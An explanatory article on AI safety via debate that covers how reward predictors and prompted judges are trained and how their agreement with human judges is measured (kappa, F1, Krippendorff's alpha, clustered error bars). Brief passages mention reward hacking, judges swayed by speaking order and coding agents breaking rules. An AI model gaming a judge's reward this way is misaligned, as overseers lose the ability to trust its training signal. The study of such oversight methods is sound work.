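# Agreement between reward predictors and human judges on AI debates as evidence of alignment

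## Debate, its human judge and the model trained to replace that judge

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two systems argue about a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) calls for a human judge but recognizes that training involves far more debates than people have time to read. It therefore proposes training another model, a reward predictor, on a sample of human decisions to predict what a person would decide, and using it to judge most of the debates. It also suggests checking the predictor by showing the same debate to it and to a person and measuring how closely their judgments match.

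The simplest measure of how well a reward predictor matches a human judge is the agreement rate, the share of debates on which they give the same verdict. A high rate appears to be evidence of alignment, meaning that the trained system reliably does what people want. The strength of that evidence depends on what the human judge had to decide, what the predictor learned from, and whether the human judge was right.

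### The game and the judge's instruction

In its basic form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the whole debate and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one side's win is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

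The debate transcript is the full written record of one debate (the question, the answers and every statement), and the human verdict is the decision a person gives after reading it. The exchange matters only for training, so afterwards a user can take the answer from step 2 and skip the rest. Training by debate rests on the hope that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

Irving and colleagues give this example of an instruction for the judge, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." They also suggest telling judges to punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, and to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. Because these rules don't ask which answer is correct, a debater with the right answer can deserve to lose. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023)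 dropped the automatic penalty for lies because their debaters sometimes made honest mistakes. They asked judges simply to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Two careful judges following different instructions can therefore give opposite verdicts on the same debate transcript. A predictor trained on verdicts given under one instruction should be compared with people judging under that same instruction.

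### From human verdicts to a reward

The technique is older than debate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games that never saw the true score. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and said which clip they preferred. A neural network assigned a number to each moment of behaviour, and adding these up gave a total for each clip, R1 and R2. The network's predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

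exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The fit is measured by cross-entropy, which is lower when the network gives a higher probability to what the person chose. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot or player to maximize predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. To allow for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues' working version assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

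Irving and colleagues cite this work without spelling out the version for debates, but the translation is short. The input is a debate transcript. The label y is 1 if the person chose debater A and 0 if the person chose debater B. The predictor outputs p, its probability that a person would choose A, and its loss on that debate is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

If the human judge chose A, a predictor that assigned A a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, using natural logarithms, and one that assigned 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. Training lowers the average loss over all the judged debates. The predictor can then score new transcripts without a human judge, and the simplest reward scheme gives p to debater A and 1 − p to debater B.

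That formula does not include the true answer. If a predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct side and the person chooses the wrong one, the loss is 2.30, and training pushes the predictor towards the person's mistake.

Irving and colleagues assume that judging a debate is easier than debating. They compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't assess a professional's individual moves can still watch two professionals play, see who has the higher score at the end, and conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player. They infer from this assumption that the reward predictor can be less capable than the debaters and needs less data. On the web page announcing the proposal, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), they write that they eventually want the judges to be people or models trained from "sparse human judgements".

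This is a reasonable bet, but it treats two different tasks as one. Scoring a finished game of Go is easy because a rule determines the score. Predicting a particular reader's judgment also requires predicting where that reader skims, loses patience or is misled by a confident tone, and the Go comparison gives no reason to think this takes little data. Some human errors will also be random, and a predictor can learn at most how often those occur.

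### A judge who has not read the story

In their original proposal, Irving and colleagues tested debate only on a toy problem with images of handwritten digits. A test in ordinary language needs questions with known answers, debaters who know more than the judge, and a judge who cannot look up the answer. Much of the later work uses a single dataset to meet these requirements.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). One group of readers had 45 seconds with the text, and another had as long as they liked. The correct answer is the one that a majority of the untimed readers chose, and the dataset includes only questions that most of those readers called answerable and unambiguous. The hard subset is the 3,360 questions, about half of the total, that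 most of the timed readers got wrong.

Michael and colleagues turned the hard questions into debates by hiding the text from the judge. Each debate concerned a science fiction story and two of the four options, the correct one and the wrong one that readers had most often found tempting. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only what they wrote, up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. Debates between people revealed 3.5% of the story on average. General knowledge was little help because the stories are fiction. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so any confidence the judge had at the end came from the debate.

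The set-up represents greater ability by giving the debaters more information than the judge. This is a real limitation, because an AI system that reasons better than its judge may be hard to follow in ways that one that only has more information is not. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) withhold no information from the judges. They have a strong model play both debaters and argue about little-known scientific and technological developments before non-experts or weaker models.

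As a baseline for debate, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, chosen at random, and so is on the wrong side half of the time. The judge can ask the expert questions but hears from no opponent. They meant consultancy as a worst case of the usual practice of training on human ratings, in which a person rates a system's output without hearing any objections. If judges do no better with debate than with consultancy, the opponent is not helping them.

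### A predictor built this way

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, built roughly the kind of reward predictor that the 2018 proposal describes. They further trained GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from two earlier studies of the reading task. The labels were each human judge's verdict and stated confidence, from 50% to 100%. They kept these labels even though they estimated that about one verdict in ten may have been wrong.

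Arnesen and colleagues gave the model extra training because the probabilities it gave when asked were overconfident and because it agreed with consultants too often. It sided with them 72% of the time, though they were right only half the time. Even after the training, the percentages the model wrote out were less reliable than the probabilities it assigned internally to each debater's name, so the researchers used the internal ones.

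A debater makes several speeches but the verdict comes only at the end, so those probabilities have to be converted into a reward for each speech. In the two-turn debates that Arnesen and colleagues use, one debater writes two alternative speeches at each turn, so the debate branches into four finished transcripts, which the predictor scores. A second-turn speech gets the score of its own transcript, and an opening speech gets the average score of the two transcripts that contain it. If one opening leads to scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and the other to 0.5 and 0.3, their rewards are 0.7 and 0.4. Arnesen and colleagues multiply the difference by 7 and convert it to a probability with the logistic function, which gives about 0.89. They then train the debater toward preferring the first opening to the second with that probability. A small change in the predictor's confidence therefore changes what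 the debater learns, even when it would not change the verdict.

None of this tests the assumption that judging is easier than debating, because the debaters were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and the predictor was the much stronger general model. About 1,600 transcripts were enough to adjust a model that could already read and argue, which is a weaker result than showing that a model can learn to judge from little data.

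Michael and colleagues had suggested that an automated judge could learn to predict people's stated probabilities, the correct answers, or some mixture of the two. Correct answers seem the better target where they exist, but a model trained on them is not trained to predict human verdicts, and its disagreements with people may be improvements. The stories in the reading task are also in the public domain, so a language model may already have been trained on them. It could then learn to pick the right answer from memory and ignore the debate, in which case the debaters would learn little from its rewards. Michael and colleagues thought that training on human verdicts might help with this, but were unsure that it would be enough.

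### Judges that never saw a human verdict

Most current experiments skip the human labels altogether. They use a prompted judge: a general language model that receives instructions for judging debates and no training on human verdicts about them. (Automated judge covers both a prompted judge and a reward predictor.)

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, use a different game, a proposer-critic debate. One player solves a mathematics problem, the other criticises the solution, and the judge accepts or rejects the final answer. The critic does not have to defend a rival answer. The judge is a smaller model than the one being trained and does not change during training. It votes eight times on each debate, and the proposer's reward is the share of votes to accept, so six votes to accept give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.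 Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise show the judge a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and ask whether the resulting label is a better reward than one given without the critic.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why the judge is a model. Many tasks have no automatic test of success, so a model has to supply the reward. A single attempt at a long task can now run to millions of tokens, which no person can read at the speed that training demands. They still see a role for people in designing the rules of the debate, auditing the results and revising the protocol. Human judges are expensive even in experiments without training. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by human judges and more than 75,000 by language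 models.

A reward predictor is trained to match human verdicts on debates, so it should agree well with people on similar debates. A prompted judge has not been trained this way. It may resemble human judges because its general training drew on human writing and human ratings, but it may not, so a good agreement rate for one kind of automated judge is weak evidence about the other. Kenton and colleagues compare their judge with an answer key, not with human verdicts. Their results measure judge accuracy, meaning the share of debates the judge gets right or a related statistic, and don't show whether people would have voted the same way.

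### Verdict, key and considered judgment

An invented debate shows how many things a verdict might be compared with. The hidden text is a story, and the question is why a lighthouse keeper puts out his lamp. Debater A answers that he is saving oil, and quotes a line about a drum that will not last until Friday. Debater B answers that he means to wreck a ship, and quotes a line saying he had waited eleven years for the *Marigold*. In the last turn of the debate, A replies that a man may wait eleven years for a ship because his brother is on board.

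The judge likes A's reply and votes for A, which is the human verdict. The predictor reads the same transcript and gives B a probability of 0.7, so the predictor's verdict is B. The answer key also has B, which counts as the correct answer. If the judge had the whole story and a free afternoon, and someone pointed out her habit of siding with whoever speaks last, her considered judgment might be that the keeper began by saving oil, then recognised the ship and left the lamp dark, and that neither option is right by itself.

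On this debate, the predictor disagrees with the human judge but matches the answer key. If it had chosen A, as the judge did, its agreement rate would have been higher and its accuracy lower.

The gap between the key and considered judgment shows up in real data. The key in the reading task is a majority vote of readers. When Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who could see the story, to rate the answer marked correct, the debaters called it completely arguable 10% of the time and leaned towards calling it incorrect another 3%. Questions about what someone ought to do usually have no key.

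Considered judgment nevertheless matters most for alignment. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest defining alignment by the answer people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, could think for as long as they liked and had their biases pointed out to them. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell are not sure the idea is well defined for real people, and they expect people to keep disagreeing even under those conditions. Nobody can collect such judgments in bulk. The 2018 check compares a predictor's verdicts with a person's, both of which are available for any debate, including one whose answer nobody knows.

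## Measuring agreement between two sets of verdicts

Measuring agreement requires two verdicts on every debate in a sample, one from a person and one from the reward predictor. Each judge's overall acceptance rate isn't enough, because two judges who each accept 75% of proposed answers could agree on anywhere from half of the debates to all of them.

### The same debate for both judges

Both judges should follow the same instruction, read the same finished transcript and have the same background material. Otherwise a disagreement may come from what they read rather than how they judge. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) followed this rule in a study of prompted judges. Fifteen people had rated each of 631 opening speeches from 1 to 5, and 23 language models then rated the same speeches using a prompt that followed the people's instructions.

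Neither judge should know the other's verdict. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two eye specialists who examined the same 60 dogs without seeing each other's grades. In a debate, the transcript can reveal the human judge's verdict, since a judge who asks "where is the quote for that?" shows which side she doubts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the human judge comment between rounds in some debates and later had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcripts. The model's confidence matched its accuracy better in the debates with comments, and they think this is probably because it could read what the human judge wrote. Debates in which the judge stays silent avoid the problem.

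The predictor's training data must also leave out the test transcripts, and preferably every other debate on the same questions, or the agreement rate will partly reflect memorization. Human judges can also be influenced by debates they remember. Carro and colleagues avoided this by having each person judge only one debate, which is expensive because every verdict needs a new person.

### Both speaking orders

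A judge may favour whoever speaks first, or last, regardless of the arguments. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side that spoke last. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that compare edited images, one judge reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the two images swapped places. Noise explains only a little of this, because the same judge reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when given the identical question again.

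The evidence about people is less clear. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate between two language models about which suspect in a detective story was guilty. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories, and that side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the difference could also have arisen because the second pair of stories was harder. Khan and colleagues found that position had little effect on human judges and the largest effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

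Judging each debate in both orders shows whether the order affects the verdicts. When the debaters write their statements simultaneously, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, researchers only need to print each round in the opposite order. When the debaters take turns, the second debater responds to the first, so researchers have to run a new debate with the other side opening. The same predictor can judge both versions, but different people should judge each one, because reading one version affects how a person judges the other.

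Randomising the speaking order and pooling the results does not stop a shared bias from inflating agreement. Suppose that the predictor and the human judge both ignore the arguments, and each independently votes for the first speaker 70% of the time. They agree on 58% of debates (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). With a random order, each still picks each debater half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 50%, and the extra 8 points look like a shared view of the arguments. Showing the predictor the reverse of the order the person saw reveals the bias, because agreement then drops to 42%.

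Some researchers keep only the verdicts that stay the same when the order of the two sides is swapped. This leaves some debates without a verdict, and it would also overstate the predictor's agreement with human judges. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four models on pairs of answers. The models' verdicts matched the reference on 60–69% of the pairs where order made no difference, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it did. Training needs a reward for every debate, so the main agreement rate should cover every debate, with a separate figure for those where swapping the order changes the predictor's verdict.

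### The agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

Here is an invented example with 400 proposer-critic debates. In each one, a person and the predictor decide whether to accept the proposed answer.

| | Predictor accepts | Predictor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Person rejects | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

For these debates the agreement rate, p_o, comes to 80%:

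p_o = (270 + 50) / 400 = 0.80.

That sounds good until one considers a predictor that accepts everything. It would agree with people 75% of the time without reading a word.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. The first step is to work out how often the two judges would agree if each kept its own rate of accepting but the verdicts were otherwise unrelated. People accept 75% of the answers and the predictor accepts 80%, so chance agreement is

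p_c = (0.75 × 0.80) + (0.25 × 0.20) = 0.65.

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c) = (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.43.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for anything worse than chance. The predictor that accepts everything scores 0. Published scales label ranges of kappa with words like "slight" or "almost perfect", but Kowalska and colleagues warn that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

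Part of the shortfall could come from the predictor accepting 20 more answers than people do. But even with those totals, the two could have matched on 380 debates, which would give a kappa of 0.86. So most of the disagreement is about which answers to accept rather than how many.

### The missed rejections

The predictor rejected only half of the 100 answers that people rejected. Neither the 80% nor the 0.43 shows this, and it is the most important fact in the table when the predictor is used as a reward. People rejected 50 of the 320 answers that the predictor accepted, so nearly one in six of its rewards goes to an answer that people rejected.

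*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains why errors in this direction do the most harm. Rewarding a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. This argument is about wrong answers, so it applies to human rejections to the extent that people reject answers for good reasons. In a zero-sum game, a missed rejection also denies the critic a reward for persuading the person. The 30 errors in the other direction do some harm too, since each one rewards a critic who failed to persuade the person.

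Per-class measures bring these errors into view by scoring acceptances and rejections separately. The simplest is the share of each kind of human verdict that the predictor reproduces, here 90% of acceptances and 50% of rejections. The average of the two, 70%, is the balanced accuracy, on which a predictor that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. F1 also takes account of false alarms. For one class, it is twice the number of debates on which both judges gave that verdict, divided by the total number of times either judge gave it:

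- F1 for acceptances = 2 × 270 / (300 + 320) ≈ 0.87
- F1 for rejections = 2 × 50 / (100 + 80) ≈ 0.56

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these two scores, about 0.71. It counts the two classes equally even though one is three times as common. A predictor that accepts everything gets 0.86 for acceptances and 0 for rejections, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43, although its agreement rate is just 5 points lower. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses macro-F1 for this reason, with the correct answers in place of human verdicts. In the three pairs of models where debate helped the judge, F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong answers and by only 4 to 7 for correct ones.

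Kenton and colleagues use another summary, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is calculated from all four cells of the table and is less sensitive than accuracy to an uneven mix of verdicts. In the example it is 0.43, almost the same as kappa. Like kappa, it doesn't show which kind of error is more common, so the table should always accompany it.

### When one verdict is rare

Kappa can be very low even when agreement is high. In the study of dogs' eyes, the two specialists judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. For the left eyes, they both said yes 52 times and no once, and they disagreed 7 times. They agreed on 88% of the eyes, but kappa was only 0.18, because two specialists who said yes that often would have agreed on 86% by chance. Kowalska and colleagues then altered the data so that the specialists agreed on yes 27 times and on no 26 times, still with 7 disagreements.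 The agreement rate was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

Statisticians call this a paradox, but the low kappa seems reasonable here. In the original data, eight eyes got a no from at least one specialist, and the specialists agreed on only one of those, so there was hardly any evidence that they could recognise the same bad eyes. But a low kappa can also depend on a handful of cases. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, found kappas near zero or below between some prompted judges and people. It attributes most of the negative values to the rarity of certain violations, which let a few disagreements outweigh many easy matches.

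The agreement rate also depends on the share of answers that people accept. The table below varies only that share. The predictor still accepts 90% of the answers that people accept and rejects half of those that people reject, as in the 400-debate example.

| People accept | Agreement rate | Kappa | F1 for rejections | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 70% |
| 75% | 80% | 0.43 | 0.56 | 70% |
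| 95% | 88% | 0.24 | 0.29 | 70% |

As the proposer improves and people accept more of its answers, the agreement rate rises from 70% to 88%, even though the predictor hasn't improved. Kappa and F1 also change, but balanced accuracy doesn't, which makes it the best of these for comparing samples with different mixes of verdicts. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing judges, arguing that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. The recommendation also applies here because human verdicts, though not ground truth, are what the predictor is supposed to predict. However, balanced accuracy doesn't show how often the rare verdict occurs, and therefore how many rewards could be affected.

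*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected figures, so readers can distinguish inconsistent judging from an effect of skewed labels. Reporting both is sensible for debates too.

The problem mostly disappears when two debaters defend rival answers and researchers assign the sides at random. If either judge picks debater A half the time, chance agreement is exactly 50% and kappa is 2p_o − 1. An agreement rate of 80% then gives a kappa of 0.60, so reporting the rate is enough. Some researchers apply the same formula to skewed data, under the name prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa. This is a bad idea for a reward predictor, because the result would be 0.60 both for the 400 debates above and for a predictor that missed 80 of the 100 rejections and made no other mistake.

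### Several people per debate

Kappa compares two judges. When several people read each debate and not everyone reads every debate, Krippendorff's alpha is more convenient. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o, the observed disagreement, is the probability that two verdicts on the same debate differ. D_e, the expected disagreement, is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool of all verdicts differ. In the example, D_o is 0.20. The pool holds 800 verdicts, 620 to accept and 180 to reject, so D_e is 2 × 620 × 180 / (800 × 799), or about 0.35, and alpha is about 0.43. With two judges and no missing verdicts, alpha and kappa are usually this close.

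Alpha can use any debate with at least two verdicts, whereas Fleiss' kappa, another measure for several raters, requires researchers to throw out every item with a missing rating. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated panels of raters and deleted up to half of the ratings at random. Alpha stayed close to its true value, but Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20% when half the ratings were gone. On complete data the two measures gave practically identical values. Alpha also works for ratings on a scale, although confidence scores and rankings raise other problems.

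Alpha treats all judges as interchangeable, including the predictor. With five people and one predictor, only five of the 15 pairs of verdicts on each debate include the predictor. A high alpha could therefore mainly reflect agreement among the people. It is better to calculate alpha for the people alone and compare the predictor with them separately.

### How precise the figures are

If the 400 debates are independent, the standard error of the agreement rate is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.02. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 80% plus or minus about 4 points (1.96 standard errors), or 76% to 84%. The interval for kappa is wider, from roughly 0.32 to 0.53. The predictor catches 50% of human rejections, but this estimate is based on only 100 debates, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way.

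Debates are often not independent. Suppose that the 400 debates cover 100 questions, with four debates on each. If the predictor misunderstands a question, it will probably disagree with people on all four. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the results for one question go together. It is 0 if agreement on one debate gives no clue about the others, and 1 if all four always go the same way. With m debates per question, the variance of the agreement rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

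1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + (3 × 0.3) = 1.9, if ρ is 0.3.

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 1.9, about 1.38, so the margin of error rises from 3.9 points to 5.4. The 400 debates carry as much information as about 210 independent ones. More debates on the same questions would help little, because even a thousand on each of the 100 questions would be equivalent to only about 333 independent debates. Researchers who can collect 400 human verdicts should collect them on 400 different questions if they can.

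Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula that doesn't require equal groups or a separate estimate of ρ. Each debate scores s = 1 if the judges agree and 0 if they don't, and s̄ is the average score. Then

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different debates on the same question. If debates on a question tend to go the same way, the products are mostly positive and the interval widens. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller's clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

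Verdicts can cluster by story, judge and debate as well as by question. One story can supply several questions, one person may judge dozens of debates, and judging 400 debates in both orders doesn't produce 800 independent results. In their experiments with human judges, Khan and colleagues let each story appear only once.

Resampling gives intervals for any of these measures, including macro-F1, without a special formula. Researchers draw 100 questions at random from the 100 with replacement, so some come up more than once and others not at all. They take every debate on each drawn question, with both judges' verdicts, and recalculate the measure. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* resamples by task this way. Keeping each question's verdicts together matters. Zapf and colleagues tested an older procedure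 for alpha that doesn't keep each item's ratings together and also holds the expected disagreement fixed. Its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

Using the same debates also makes it easier to compare two predictors. Suppose one agrees with people on 80% of the 400 debates and the other on 84%. If researchers treat these as separate samples, the difference is 4 points, give or take 5.3, and could easily be zero. But both predictors tend to go wrong on the same difficult debates. Miller recommends taking the difference debate by debate, which removes the variation they share. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to 3.8 points, just enough to show that the second predictor is better (again assuming the debates are independent).

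### Where the disagreements fall

A single figure for all debates can hide large differences in agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three prompted judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas were between 0.56 and 0.75, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Agreement can also vary with the source of the text. One model that Sternlicht and colleagues tested rated speeches by human experts about 4 out of 5, much as people did. It rated speeches generated by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did.

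Separate figures for each topic also help identify a predictor that has learned only which topics' answers people tend to accept. For example, people might accept 90% of the answers on one topic and 10% on another, equally common topic. A predictor that accepts the same shares but picks the answers at random within each topic would agree with people on 82% of the debates. Its kappa would be 0.64 over all the debates but 0 within each topic.

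Researchers should also report agreement separately by difficulty and closeness. An agreement rate of 80% could consist of 95% on 240 one-sided debates and 57.5% on 160 close ones, and a person's judgment is hardest to replace on the close ones. Researchers should choose the groups before they see the results and keep them few, since a group of 40 debates has a margin of error of about 12 points. They should also avoid defining closeness by the predictor's own probabilities, because debates it got confidently wrong would then count as one-sided. The human judge's confidence is a better measure, as is disagreement among several people who read the same transcript. Where people do disagree, though, one person may predict another's verdict only about 57.5% of the time.

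## Which human judges the predictor is compared with

The 2018 proposal is to show the same debate to the predictor and to "a person", but how often they agree depends heavily on who that person is. Researchers can compare the predictor with one ordinary reader, the majority of a panel, an expert or, in principle, someone's considered judgment. The same predictor can agree 74% of the time with one of these and 90% of the time with another.

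### The agreement ceiling

Suppose that each debate has a majority view, the verdict that most readers would give, and that each person independently gives it 85% of the time. Two people agree when both give the majority view or neither does:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745.

A predictor that always gives the majority view agrees with each person 85% of the time. That is more than ten points higher than the rate at which two people agree with each other, but only because the predictor never gives the minority view. If a tempting wrong answer persuaded 85% of readers in every debate, the predictor would be wrong every time and still score 85%.

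A predictor that sees only the transcript can't score higher than this on average, because it gives one verdict per debate and can at best match the majority. The maximum score depends on which human verdicts the predictor is compared with. The table below adds a predictor that gives the majority view 90% of the time, and assumes that everyone's departures from the majority view are independent.

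| Target | Agreement of another person | Agreement of a predictor that gives the majority view 90% of the time | Agreement of a predictor that always gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 74.5% | 78% | 85% |
| Majority of three people | 81% | 85% | 94% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 85% | 90% | 100% |
| An expert who shares the majority view on 80% of debates | 71% | 74% | 80% |

When both are compared with the same target, the middle predictor's lead over a person is only about four points. A common mistake is to compare figures from different rows, such as the predictor's 85% agreement with a panel of three and the 74.5% agreement between two people, which makes the lead look like more than ten points.

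The last row is the most relevant to alignment. Considered judgment would behave like the expert here, except that nobody knows how often it matches the majority view. If the two disagree on a fifth of debates, even a predictor that always matches the majority of ordinary readers would agree with considered judgment only 80% of the time, and collecting more of those readers' verdicts wouldn't raise that figure. Researchers can at least estimate how often the two disagree by giving a small sample of readers the hidden text and plenty of time.

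Real debates also vary in how much they divide people. If half of them were unanimous and the other half split 70–30, the ceiling against one person would still be 85%, but two people would agree 79% of the time. Pairwise agreement therefore doesn't determine the ceiling, and researchers need several verdicts on each debate to estimate it. But small panels make the ceiling look too high. On a debate that truly divides people 50–50, the larger side of a three-person panel holds 75% of the votes on average, because three votes can't split evenly.

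For the main check, it makes sense to compare the predictor with new individuals from the population that supplied the training verdicts, since the predictor learned to predict that population's verdicts. A panel is useful for finding out how much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

### Replacing one judge with a model

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out one human annotator at a time and test whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

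Suppose three people vote A, A and B on a debate, and the model predicts A. When the test leaves out the person who voted B, the model matches both remaining votes and that person matches neither. When it leaves out one of the people who voted A, the remaining votes are A and B, so the model and that person each match one, and a tie counts in favour of both.

For each person, this gives the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. A statistical test then checks whether the model's share is larger than the person's share minus ε, an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if the test finds its share large enough for at least half of the people, after a correction for running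 several tests.

With ε at 0.2, a model that trails an expert by 15 points can pass, given enough items. That margin may be acceptable for labeling a dataset cheaply, but it is too large for a reward predictor, whose errors affect every update of the debaters. It would be better to set ε to zero and report the size of the gap.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations between a user and different chatbots. Of the ten tasks, this is probably the closest to picking the winner of a debate. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority vote 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time, but the first figure measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between individuals. In the main experiment, GPT-4o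 didn't win against any expert. With only about 82 items per expert, this doesn't prove that the model was worse.

The test has the same limitation as the ceiling example. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when verdicts fall into categories, the judge that scores best on their test always predicts the majority vote, so a model that rightly disagreed with the majority would score lower. A model can also pass because the human judges were poor, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well those judges agreed with one another.

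### Debatable Intelligence

Sternlicht and colleagues' *Debatable Intelligence* applies a replacement test to 631 debate speeches from IBM's work on Project Debater, a system built to debate humans. The speeches cover 76 topics and average 614 words. Human experts delivered 152 of them, and automatic systems produced the rest, some by generating text and others by combining arguments that people had written. Fifteen raters per speech indicated how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

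Sternlicht and colleagues took every pair of raters who had at least 50 speeches in common and calculated a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in rating more than small ones. They then replaced each rater in the pair with a model in turn and averaged the results. Several models agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed with them more closely. As in the ceiling example, a model can achieve this by staying close to the typical rating, so the result doesn't show that Qwen is a better judge of speeches than the raters.

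The second measure, Kendall's tau, compares the order in which a model ranks the speeches with the order given by the average of all 15 human ratings. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently badly, and larger ones generally did better, although o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, still lagged. Most of the larger models did slightly better when asked to justify their scores before giving them. Averaging the scores of several strong models didn't help.

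The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a higher kappa than the 70-billion version but a lower tau, meaning that its ranking was less like the human one. Kappa depends on whether a model uses the scale as individual people do, while tau depends only on the order. In this study, which model is the better judge therefore depends on whether the target is one rater or the average of 15. The kappas are also noisy, because pairs of raters had few speeches in common.

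The strong models also gave lower scores than people did, mainly to the machine-made speeches, so they exaggerated the gap between good and bad speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that the models' scores were lower partly because averaging 15 people's scores hides any single harsh rater, whereas a model's harshness stays visible. When they gave the five best judges 152 new speeches by GPT-4.1, all five scored them above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unknown whether the models' agreement with people carried over to them.

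A judge's harshness doesn't change who wins a debate if it lowers both sides' scores equally. In a proposer-critic debate, there is no second answer to mark down, so a harsh judge rejects more answers. The study provides little other evidence about debates because its judges rated single speeches. These speeches had no rebuttals, so the study doesn't test whether a judge notices an unanswered point. The models were also all prompted judges that had not been trained on these ratings.

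### How selection shapes the target

Researchers rarely use everyone they recruit. Khan and colleagues hired 30 annotators and kept 21. The annotators first spent a week practising on 24 easy questions, with the correct answers shown afterwards. They then judged 24 hard questions without seeing the answers. Khan and colleagues dropped everyone whose agreement with the consensus was in the bottom quarter or whose written explanations they rated as low quality.

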